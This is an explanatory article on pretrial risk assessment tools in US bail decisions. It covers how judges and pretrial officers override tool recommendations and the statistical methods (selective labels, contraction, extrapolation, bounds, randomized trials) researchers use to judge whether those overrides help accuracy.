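# When Judges Override Pretrial Risk Assessments: Effects on Accuracy and Racial Disparity

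## Bail decisions, risk scores and what counts as an override

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a scoring formula that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Many American courts use one. The judge sees the result, often with a recommendation, but does not have to follow it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Researchers dispute whether overrides reduce or increase missed court dates and new arrests, and whether they widen the gap between Black and white defendants. Answering these questions requires distinguishing what the tool produced, what the judge ordered and what then happened to the defendant.

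### From arrest to the bail decision

A bail decision sets the terms on which someone leaves jail while a case is pending. Because it comes before any finding of guilt, the court may not use it to punish. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, an October 2026 guide from the R Street Institute, a think tank, says restrictions at this stage must serve only to bring the person back to court and, where the facts support it, to protect the public. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, summarizes the law's stated aim as setting the lowest bail that will achieve both. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that nearly five million people a year are jailed while the law still presumes them innocent.

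A judge has several options. The mildest is release on recognizance, which requires only a promise to return to court. An unsecured bond adds a sum that the defendant owes only if he breaks the terms. The judge can also attach conditions that require no upfront payment, such as supervision by a pretrial officer or drug testing. Money bail, or a secured bond, requires payment or security before release. Preventive detention keeps defendants in jail regardless of what they could pay. Judges can also combine options. Of the people whom Virginia's courts placed on pretrial supervision in fiscal year 2025, 40% also had a secured bond, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

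Judges make bail decisions quickly, and Albright describes the process in Kentucky, where they decide by telephone. After police book a defendant into jail, a pretrial services officer, who is a court employee, interviews the defendant and calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer calls a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has yet reviewed the charges. Eight recorded calls that the state had posted on its website by 2019 included the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the list of charges and an account of the incident that quoted the police report.

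In-person hearings are common elsewhere, but they also last only minutes, and some places struggle to hold them promptly. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) surveyed 89 counties and two cities and found that almost 40% of the sparsely populated jurisdictions could not hold a first appearance within 24 hours.

### A points scale at work: Kentucky, 2011 to 2013

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a checklist that an officer could add up by hand, unlike some tools, which have hundreds of inputs. The state's pretrial agency fitted a statistical model to its own court records to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a failure to appear (FTA), then converted the model into points. From March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, the checklist had twelve questions.

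| Question | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and a year's residence in the area? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for FTA, or a prior FTA on a felony or misdemeanor? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior FTA on a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
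| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

Police arrest Reed, an invented defendant, for a misdemeanor assault. He has an open drug possession case (7 points), once missed a court date on a misdemeanor (2) and has one misdemeanor conviction (2). He moved to the county four months ago, so he fails the address question (2). He works full time, which counts as support, and nothing else on the list applies. His total is 13, the top of the moderate band. If he had lost his job the week before and had nobody supporting him, he would score 14 and the officer would report him as high risk.

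More than half of Reed's points come from the open case. A defendant with an open case and nothing else against him would already score 7, which is moderate. The judge would not be able to tell that defendant from Reed, because officers passed on only the risk level. Under the version in force until March 17, 2011, an open case added 5 points, a past failure to appear added 4, and the high band began at 13. If someone had vouched for Reed, he would have scored 11 with his job and 12 without it, both moderate.

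### From a score to a recommendation

Reed's score of 13 is a loose prediction. It ranks him between people who score 12 and people who score 14, and the label "moderate" doesn't give the judge a probability. To use the score to decide what to do with him, somebody has to choose a cutoff and attach an action to each side of it.

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Reed, who scores 13 with a job, gets a recommendation of release, but he would get no recommendation without the job. Albright shows that 90% of cases fell below the cutoff of 14, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The formula and its predictions would have been the same, but Reed would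 have had no recommendation even with a job. The number of overrides in a court therefore depends partly on where officials set the cutoff, which makes it a poor measure of how far judges distrust the prediction itself.

Other places use a table with more than one dimension, such as Virginia's Praxis. An officer looks up the defendant's risk level and type of charge (a nonviolent felony, say, or a violent misdemeanor) and reads off a recommendation to release or detain. Two defendants with the same predicted risk can therefore get different recommendations if their charges differ. Localities often write their own tables. In *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023) collected tables from 29 Indiana counties that all used the same risk tool, to examine how each county weighed risk against the charge.

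The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which replaced Kentucky's own scale in July 2013, keeps the prediction and the recommendation in separate documents. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. It has nine inputs:

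- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offense is violent (with a further item for those aged 20 or younger)
- a charge pending at the time of arrest
- a prior misdemeanor conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

The old Kentucky scale gave one total, but the PSA makes three predictions, each from its own selection of these inputs. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official guide, defines failure to appear as missing a hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. New criminal arrest means any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons, and new violent criminal arrest means the same for a violent offense. The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for each of the first two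 and a flag, either present or absent, for the third. A missed court date from last year raises a defendant's scores for both failure to appear and new arrest, while one from five years ago raises only the score for failure to appear. Age does not affect the score for failure to appear. The PSA would not use Reed's job or address, so he would not need to be interviewed.

A jurisdiction that adopts the PSA must write its own Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. In Virginia, which began piloting the PSA in place of its older tool in 2024, judges use the matrix only after deciding to release someone. The Praxis recommends release or detention, but the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services points out that the PSA and the matrix recommend neither there.

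These tools are now common. In 2026 Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists another 148 counties and cities, including Los Angeles County, Cook County and three places that adopted it this year. Virginia's pretrial agencies serve 124 of the state's 133 cities and counties. They completed 42,270 investigations in fiscal year 2025, most of them with the state's older tool, and the state expects to have the PSA everywhere by the end of 2028. In *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties*, a slide presentation to Hawaii's legislators, Petis (2026) counts 23 states besides Hawaii whose bail laws provide for pretrial risk assessment.

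### What counts as an override

A harsh override is a decision to detain someone the tool recommends releasing, or to set stricter terms than it recommends. A lenient override is a decision to release someone the tool recommends detaining, or to set easier terms. In Kentucky, demanding $2,500 bail from Reed would be a harsh override if he scored 13 but not if he scored 14, because the state's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. For the same reason, lenient overrides could not occur under that law. Both kinds can occur under Virginia's Praxis. Where Virginia uses the PSA, detaining a defendant contradicts no recommendation, however low the scores.

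Overriding an assessment usually takes little effort. Kentucky judges had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk," were enough. By contrast, a 2026 Oklahoma bill, SB1618, requires courts to document any deviation from the assessment, according to ALEC, a conservative association of state legislators.

Money bail makes an override harder to define. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in Fayette County, Kentucky. In August 2018 a judge set his bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The judge had not ordered detention, but a researcher working from jail records would see that White was detained.

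Suppose Reed and another man both score 13, and the judge sets bail at $2,500 for each. The other man's sister pays that afternoon, but Reed stays in jail. Classifying cases by the judge's order gives two harsh overrides. Classifying them by who stayed in jail gives one, and the two men are counted differently only because of their families' savings. The two methods also disagree when a tool recommends detention and the judge sets bail that the defendant has no hope of raising. The order then looks like a lenient override, while the jail record looks like compliance.

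Albright classifies decisions by the judge's order. "Harsh bail" means that the judge demanded money or detained the defendant outright, and "lenient bail" means that the judge asked for no money. This method records the judge's choice but groups a defendant who pays within the hour with one who waits months in jail for trial. Classifying by jail status separates those defendants, but it mixes the judge's choice with the defendant's means. Jail status also depends on local law. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant there cannot turn to a bondsman for money he lacks, and a given bail amount may keep more people in jail than it would in a state that allows such bonds. A Kentucky judge can also change the terms on learning that a defendant has not paid after 24 hours, so a study of first decisions may count an override that the judge undid the next day.

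Pretrial officers can also depart from the tool before a case reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. She found that in Virginia, an officer who disagrees with the Praxis can enter a different staff recommendation and justify it to the court in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Some get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without a formal override. One officer said he advised against release in rape cases so that any blame would fall elsewhere: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me."

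Officers can also change the score itself. One told Riley that when a defendant was on the edge of a recommendation, he would alter the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the result changed. Others differed in how they read the rules. Within a single Virginia agency, one officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment and a colleague required 30. For someone like Reed, one point short of the high band, that difference could determine which recommendation the judge received. A formal override by an officer leaves a record, so a researcher can check whether a judge who seemed to depart from the tool's recommendation was following the officer's advice. But an altered answer is recorded as part of the score, so a judge who accepts the resulting recommendation appears in the data to have agreed with the tool.

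## How researchers judge whether an override was right

Researchers can check a lenient override by seeing whether the defendant returned to court after release. Harsh overrides are harder to check because they can keep the defendant in jail. If a Kentucky judge sets bail at $2,500 for Reed, who has a risk score of 13, and Reed cannot pay, researchers cannot observe whether he would have skipped a hearing or been arrested again had he been released.

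### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Outcomes, or "labels," exist only for the people the judge released, so the judge's decisions determine which data exist. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in lending, which he encountered as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether his model or the loan officers were right when the model was stricter, but there were no records for loans the model would have approved and the officers refused.

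The gaps do harm mainly because judges detain the people who worry them, rather than detaining people at random. Sometimes judges act on private information, which means facts they can see but the tool does not use, such as the details of the charge or signs of mental illness. An invented court with 1,000 defendants, whom the tool sorts into five bands, shows how this affects the numbers. The last column shows how many defendants in each band would commit pretrial misconduct if the court released them all, which no real researcher could see in full.

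| Risk band | Defendants | Misconduct potential | Would commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| 3 | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| 4 | 200 | 18% | 36 |
| 5 (highest) | 200 | 32% | 64 |

The tool recommends releasing bands one to four. If the court followed it in every case, 86 of the 800 released defendants (10.75%) would commit misconduct.

Judge Hale also releases 800 people, but she detains 50 from band four and releases 50 from band five in their place. Both groups are average for their bands, so she avoids 9 bad outcomes and adds 16, for a total of 93, or 11.6% of the people she releases. Judge Moreno makes the same number of overrides in the same two bands, but the 50 people she detains have a misconduct potential of 40%, and the 50 she releases have one of 8%. She avoids 20 bad outcomes and adds 4, for a total of 70, or 8.75%.

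Suppose a researcher has only Moreno's records and wants to know whether she did better than the tool. The tool would have released 800 people, but he has outcomes for only 750 of them because she detained the other 50. Of those 750, 66 committed misconduct, or 8.8%. The rate among the people Moreno released is 8.75%, so he concludes that her overrides made almost no difference, when they actually lowered misconduct by two percentage points. His estimate of the tool's rate is too low because it leaves out the 50 people she detained, who were the riskiest of the 800.

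Adjusting for the risk score barely helps. The researcher could assume that the people Moreno detained from band four were like the people she released from it. Of the 150 she released, 16 committed misconduct, or about 11%. Applying that rate to the 50 she detained gives an estimated 71 bad outcomes for the tool, far short of the true 86. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random," and it fails here because Moreno knew something that the score did not include. The exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require this assumption and a second one, "overlap," which is that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap can fail too, because the law may make some defendants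 ineligible for bail, so that no judge releases anyone like them.

### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

A second problem would remain even if every outcome were known, because a judge can have a lower misconduct rate just by using a stricter cutoff. Judge Pryor, in the same invented court, releases only bands one to three, which makes 200 harsh overrides. Of the 600 people she releases, 50 commit misconduct, or 8.3%, a lower rate than Moreno's. But Pryor ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, and the tool would have produced the same result if officials had put the cutoff below band four. Her overrides reflect her view of how many people to jail and do not improve the prediction. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) similarly warns that what looks like a mistaken prediction by a New York City judge may reflect the judge's preferences or information missing from the data.

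Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, deal with this by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge j, the comparison uses four quantities:

- R_j is her release rate, the share of her defendants who get out before trial.
- M_j is her misconduct rate, the share of those released who commit pretrial misconduct.
- s(j) is the cutoff score that would give the tool the same release rate, R_j, if it released everyone with that score or a lower one.
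- M_s(j) is the misconduct rate the tool would have at that cutoff.

The effect of her discretion is then the difference between the two misconduct rates:

ΔM_j = M_j − M_s(j)

ΔM_j is positive if the judge's departures from the tool's ranking raised misconduct and negative if they lowered it. It is zero for a judge like Pryor, who only wants to release a different number of defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Bad outcomes | M_j | M_s(j) | ΔM_j (percentage points) |
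|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 800 | 93 | 11.6% | 10.75% | +0.9 |
| Moreno | 800 | 70 | 8.75% | 10.75% | −2.0 |
| Pryor | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |
| A lottery | 800 | 120 | 15% | 10.75% | +4.25 |

Releasing people by lottery provides a useful minimum standard for judges' decisions. People chosen at random resemble the whole caseload, so their misconduct rate would be about 15% however many the court releases. A judge whose released defendants have a higher rate would do better by choosing at random.

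ΔM_j counts only misconduct, but it also reflects needless detention because the release rate is held fixed. Hale releases seven more people who commit misconduct than the tool would. Since she releases the same number of people in total, she must also detain seven more who would not have committed misconduct.

ΔM_j cannot show that a particular override was right. Of the 50 people Moreno detained from band four, 30 would have committed no misconduct. As a group, her overrides were better than the tool's recommendations, but no one could have known beforehand which 30 to release. Also, with 800 releases, luck alone commonly moves a misconduct rate by about a percentage point, more than the gap between Hale and the tool. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate what share of judges do better or worse than the tool, after correcting for this noise, rather than grading judges individually.

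The comparison also assumes that the judge is trying to prevent the misconduct the researcher counts. A judge might care much more about new arrests than about missed hearings, or might accept a higher risk from a defendant with small children. Her ΔM_j could then be positive even if she predicts misconduct as well as the tool. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they study lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and they repeat their analysis with several definitions of misconduct. ΔM_j is therefore a fair test of whether judges do what the law requires, but it is weaker evidence about why a judge falls short.

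Money bail makes judges' release and misconduct rates harder to interpret, because Angelova and colleagues count anyone who gets out of jail before trial as released. If a judge sets the same bail for two men and only the riskier one can pay, her misconduct rate is likely to be higher than if only the other man could pay, even though she made the same decisions.

Researchers can calculate M_j directly from court records. M_s(j) is harder to calculate because some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so their outcomes if released are unknown. Researchers can estimate these outcomes in several ways.

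### Contraction: borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

Many courts assign cases by rotation, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. A lenient judge releases many defendants like those a strict judge detains, and their outcomes are on record. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these records in a method they call contraction. The researcher starts with everyone the most lenient judge released, then removes people from that list, highest risk score first, until the share of the judge's defendants still released matches a stricter judge's release rate. The misconduct among those who remain is an estimate of the misconduct that would have occurred if the tool had decided whom to release at that rate.

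Suppose Judge Okafor hears 1,000 similar cases, detains 100 people from band five and releases the other 900. To match Hale's 800 releases, the researcher removes the 100 people from band five whom Okafor released. The remaining 800 people, in bands one to four, have 86 bad outcomes, which is the right answer.

It works because the tool would have detained everyone Okafor detained. Suppose instead that she has private information and detains 50 people from band four and 50 from band five, each with a 40% chance of misconduct if released. She then releases 750 people from the lowest four bands, 66 of whom commit misconduct. To reach 800, the researcher has to add 50 of the people she released from band five, about 15 of whom commit misconduct. He estimates the tool's misconduct rate at 10.1%, but the correct figure is 10.75%. As with Moreno's records, the estimate credits the tool with a judge's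 skill and makes Hale look worse than she is.

Contraction also cannot assess the tool at a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It fails if the rota gives judges different kinds of cases, for instance because Okafor works weekday mornings and Hale works Saturday nights. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead uses instrumental variables, methods that treat the chance assignment of judges as a natural experiment.

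### Extrapolation: extending the pattern across judges

Angelova and colleagues draw on all the judges in a court. Their approach is close to one that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used to estimate the average misconduct risk of Black and white defendants in New York City. The missing quantity is the average misconduct potential of everyone at or below a cutoff, which in the invented court is 10.75% for the lowest 800. If one judge had released all 800, her misconduct rate in that group would be the answer. Where no judge has, the researchers work toward it:

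1. They keep only the defendants at or below the cutoff. For each judge, they calculate the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among those she released.
2. They plot the judges on a graph, release rate against misconduct rate, and fit a line.
3. They extend the line to a release rate of 100% and read off the misconduct rate there.
4. They repeat this for other cutoffs and join up the results, so that they have a figure for the tool at every judge's release rate.

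Suppose the stricter judges in the invented court release 80% of the lowest 800 and see a misconduct rate of 9.25%, while the more lenient ones release 90% and see 10%. The misconduct rate rises by 0.75 points for each ten-point increase in the release rate. Extending that line to 100% release gives a misconduct rate of 10.75%, which is correct.

The method depends on that line continuing as it began. If the lenient judges are also better at spotting risky people, they might release 90% and still have a misconduct rate of 9.25%. The line would then be flat, and the method would estimate the tool's rate at 9.25%, which is 1.5 percentage points too low. Hale would appear to raise misconduct by 2.4 points when the true figure is 0.9, and most of Moreno's advantage would disappear.

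Older methods that compare judges make a stricter assumption, called monotonicity, that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, and others too. This is hard to believe if some judges are better at the job. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* illustrates the problem with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) wrongly holds 20 careful people liable, while the judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) wrongly holds 180 liable. The method of Angelova and colleagues does not require monotonicity. It allows judges with the same release rate to differ in skill, as long as the average relationship between release and misconduct is stable enough to extrapolate.

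Extending the line is safer over a short distance. In the city studied, many judges released nearly everyone below most cutoffs, so the line usually didn't have to be extended far. The researchers also had to adjust for judges' shifts, because night and day shifts bring in different defendants. Their adjustment assumes that a change of shift affects all judges in much the same way, so that a judge who is lenient by day is also lenient at night.

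### Bounds: assuming the best and the worst

Researchers who distrust all these assumptions can avoid them by calculating the result twice, first as if none of the detained people would have committed misconduct if released, then as if all of them would have. The true result must lie between the two.

In Moreno's records, a researcher can observe outcomes for 750 people, 66 of whom committed misconduct, and another 50 outcomes are missing. The tool's total is therefore between 66 and 116, and its misconduct rate is between 8.25% and 14.5%. Moreno's rate is 8.75%, so her ΔM is between −5.75 and +0.5 percentage points. The same calculation for Hale gives a range of −4.25 to +2 points. Because both ranges include zero, a researcher can't tell from them which judge, if either, beats the tool.

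Bounds reflect the uncertainty in the data, but they are often too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues applied this simple version to their data, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The bounds widen as judges detain more people the tool would release, so they are least informative in courts where harsh overrides are common.

Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions back. Angelova and colleagues do this in a robustness check by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and applying bounds to the few people left over. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting judges where they agree, so that if judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the researcher fills in the missing outcome as misconduct. This is reasonable if the judges' agreement rests on real knowledge, but if they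 all share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes would make it look like fact.

### Randomizing whether the judge sees the score

The methods so far use records of decisions that judges were making anyway, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the PSA in a randomly selected subset of first hearings and decided the rest without it. The judge made the final decision in every case.

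This design lets researchers estimate how much the score changes the number of errors, even though they can't count all the errors in either half of the experiment. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 800 people in each. Without the score, 93 of those released commit misconduct and 707 do not. With the score, 86 do and 714 do not. Researchers don't know how many harmless people the judge detained in either half, but because cases were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of harmless people. The judge released seven more of them with the score, and so must have detained about seven fewer. Mistaken releases also fell by seven, so the score prevented about 14 errors per 1,000 cases.

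This works even if seeing the score changes how many people the judge releases, but then somebody has to say how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a mistaken release a cost of 1 and a needless detention a cost of ℓ. (In their trial "detention" means an order for cash bail, whether or not the defendant pays it.) The effect of the score on total cost is

change in cost = (change in misconduct among those released) − ℓ × (change in harmless people released)

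with both changes measured as shares of all cases. Imagine that the judge with the score releases 850 people, of whom 100 commit misconduct and 750 do not. Compared with the half without the score, that is 7 more bad outcomes and 43 more harmless people at home. The score reduces the total cost if ℓ is greater than 7/43, or about 0.16. Someone who thinks that jailing six harmless people is a fair price for preventing one missed court date or arrest would say the score helped, but only just. D’Amour shows that the formula is a weighted combination of two figures that researchers already collect, the release rate and the share of all defendants who are released and then commit misconduct.

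The experiment relies on assumptions that its designers can partly enforce, rather than on assumptions about judges. Whether the judge sees a score must be truly random. Defendants must not know whether the judge saw one, because a defendant who heard that he had been rated low risk might behave differently for that reason alone. One case must also not affect the decision in another. For example, a judge who notices that the PSA gives weight to pending charges may start looking for them in cases without a score. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the score's effect.

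A trial of this kind measures the value of showing a judge the score, not the value of letting the judge override it. To measure the value of overrides, researchers need to compare the judge with the tool acting alone, but the tool didn't decide any case in the experiment. Outcomes are still missing for people the judge detained against the tool's recommendation, so Ben-Michael and colleagues again use bounds. These bounds can be tighter than the simple kind because, as D'Amour explains, judges release somewhat different people with the score than without it, and combining the outcomes from both halves of the trial leaves fewer cases in doubt.

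## The view that judges should mostly follow the tool

Courts adopted risk assessment tools partly because judges predict misconduct unreliably. If judges can set the recommendation aside whenever they disagree with it, each override may bring back those unreliable predictions. Angelova and colleagues describe this danger, and they cite several researchers whose results suggest that most judges would do better to follow the tool strictly. Most people who hold this view would still keep the judge but want overrides to be rare.

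The argument holds even if judges are neither prejudiced nor careless, because noise, meaning inconsistency in how people judge the same facts, causes errors by itself. Suppose a judge's risk estimates are right on average, but a little high on some days and a little low on others. Some defendants near the cutoff will then end up on the wrong side of it, as they did with Judge Hale in the invented court, whose overrides added both misconduct and needless detention. A formula may be crude, but it gives the same facts the same score every time.

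Those who favor compliance accept that judges have information the formula lacks, but doubt that judges use it well. Studies of other professions give this view some support. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that many doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were no better than random.

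### New York City, 2008 to 2013

The best-known evidence about bail comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They began with about 1.46 million New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and removed cases that involved no bail decision, such as those that ended at the first hearing. Judges released about 74% of the remaining 758,027 defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

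The researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear from a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They trained it only on released defendants and tested it on cases kept out of the training. They chose failure to appear because, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* explains, it was the only lawful basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases. In the study's main results, "crime" therefore mostly means failure to appear.

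Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% missed court, nearly four times the average for released defendants, even though judges may have chosen the safest members of this group. These rates come from recorded outcomes, so they don't depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Judges release many of the riskiest defendants, but that alone doesn't prove they rank defendants badly, since a judge who released nearly everybody would do the same. To test how judges rank defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency and compared those who worked the same courtrooms and shifts. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from every part of the model's risk ranking, including the bottom. If judges ranked defendants as the model did, these people would all have come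 from the top. Using contraction, a method that relies on outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges, the researchers estimated that following the model's ranking would have prevented as many missed court dates as the stricter judges did, while jailing only about half as many extra people.

They then simulated a policy in which the model decided every case. With the detention rate unchanged, crime fell by up to 24.7%. With the crime rate unchanged, detention fell by up to 41.9%. Among 1,000 typical defendants, the judges detained about 264, and about 112 of the others missed court. The policy would reduce the number who missed court to about 84 if the detention rate stayed the same, or the number detained to about 153 if the crime rate stayed the same.

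Both results assume that the people whom judges had jailed would have behaved like released people with similar records. This makes a model look better than it is if judges have useful private information, as Judge Moreno did. The reduction in detention depends more on this assumption, because it requires releasing at least 110 people in every 1,000 whom the judges had jailed. The contraction estimates rely on weaker assumptions and also favor the model, so the evidence that the model does better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it does.

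In another test that bears on noise, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then used its predictions to decide the cases. The predictions did better than the judges' actual decisions. They reflected the judges' usual responses to charges, records and age, but left out everything else, including the defendant's demeanor, the judge's mood and any private information. If the private information had helped more than the other omitted factors hurt, leaving them all out should have made the decisions worse.

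### The recommendation those judges already had

These judges had some guidance. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioral science organization, the case packets at New York City's first hearings from 2003 to 2019 included a release assessment. It combined the defendant's criminal history with interview answers about community ties and recommended for or against release on recognizance.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges who already had a simpler tool. The judges also had defendants' interview answers, which were not in the court records the researchers used, yet they ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the model did. This suggests that giving judges a recommendation may not be enough to correct bad predictions.

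The simulation is weaker evidence against overrides, however. Suppose the tool recommended releasing a defendant whom the new model ranked among the riskiest, and the judge released him. The simulation would count this as a mistake, even though the judge had followed the tool. To find out whether overrides caused the errors, researchers would have to compare the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues instead compared them with the predictions of a much more complex model that no judge had seen.

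### Mistakes that no preference can explain

The judges may have predicted well but had different goals from the one the model was built for. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested this possibility on the same court records, using a method from *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024). Under this method, a judge's decisions count as mistaken only if no preferences within stated limits and no private information could explain them.

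Let *a* be the cost, in the judge's eyes, of jailing someone who would have come back to court, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who then fails to appear. If she thinks the chance of a failure to appear is *p*, she should release the defendant when

p × b ≤ (1 − p) × a

which is the same as p ≤ a / (a + b). The right-hand side is her personal cutoff. A judge who hates jailing people needlessly will have a high one, and the researchers don't object to any particular value. They also let it differ between groups, so that she may be more lenient with younger defendants.

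Within a group, though, a judge who predicts accurately must apply one cutoff. Everyone she releases has a risk at or below it, and everyone she detains has a risk at or above it, so the same must be true of average risks. If some of the people she releases miss court more often, on average, than some of those she detains would have, no cutoff can fit her decisions. Her private information can't explain this, because the risk she compares with the cutoff already takes it into account.

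The researchers use lenient judges' records to set an upper limit on how many detained people would have missed court if released. A hypothetical example involves a Judge Lang and the tenth of young defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

1. The most lenient judges release 95% of this tenth, and 4% of it both get out and miss court. Even if all of the detained 5% would have missed court, the total could not exceed 9%.
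2. Lang releases 80% of the same kind of people, and 3.4% get out and miss court. That leaves at most 5.6% who sit in jail and would have missed court.
3. She detains 20%, so at most 28% of those she detains (5.6 divided by 20) would have missed court.

Lang also releases some young defendants from the riskiest tenth, and 45% of them miss court. Her releases imply a cutoff of at least 45%, which is inconsistent with the cutoff of 28% or less implied by her detentions. If that upper limit had been 60% instead of 28%, the researchers would not have judged her inconsistent, because she might have known something alarming about the apparently safe people she jailed.

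Rambachan and Ludwig applied the full statistical version of this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. At least five of them (20%) failed. The researchers tried assuming that a judge's preferences might depend on none of a defendant's traits, on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. The judges' typical error was to treat low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike, which fits the earlier finding about the riskiest 1%.

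Twenty percent is a minimum, since a judge can predict badly and still pass the test, but it doesn't show that most judges should defer to the tool. When Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule, the rule did at least as well as those judges across a range of views about how to weigh detention against missed court dates. This result supports limiting those judges' discretion more strongly than it supports limiting every judge's.

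### Ways to limit overrides

Automatic release is the most direct proposal. A court could free everyone below a chosen score without waiting for a judge, as Kentucky does for some defendants. This would prevent harsh overrides in those cases at the first decision. Judges would still decide the cases of high-risk defendants, so automatic release would not change the lenient decisions that stand out in the New York data.

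A milder rule would let judges depart from the recommendation but require written reasons, as the Oklahoma bill would. This might discourage overrides based on a passing impression. It would also give supervisors and researchers a record to check against outcomes, which Kentucky's two-word explanations over the telephone hardly provide. But the rule may not stop a judge who sincerely misjudges risk, because she can write down her mistaken reasons. The New York studies did not test whether such a rule improves decisions.

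Jung and colleagues (2020) instead made the rule simple enough for a judge to apply in her head. *Psychological AI* calls their method "select-regress-and-round." The researcher selects a few facts that predict failure to appear, fits a regression to weight them, then rescales the weights and rounds them to small whole numbers. Jung and colleagues' bail rule needed only age and past failures to appear.

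For example, suppose a regression gives a weight of 1.2 to a past failure to appear and 0.75 to being under 26. Multiplying both by 2.5 gives 3 and 1.875, which round to 3 and 2. If the court releases everyone who scores below 4, then Reed, who has missed one court date, is released if he is 30 but not if he is 22. His open drug case, which weighed heavily in Kentucky, adds no points. Rounding loses detail, but some of that detail reflects accidents in the data used to fit the regression, so a rounded rule may predict new cases about as well as the original regression. A judge can also see exactly how the rule reaches its result, which makes it easier both to trust and to dispute.

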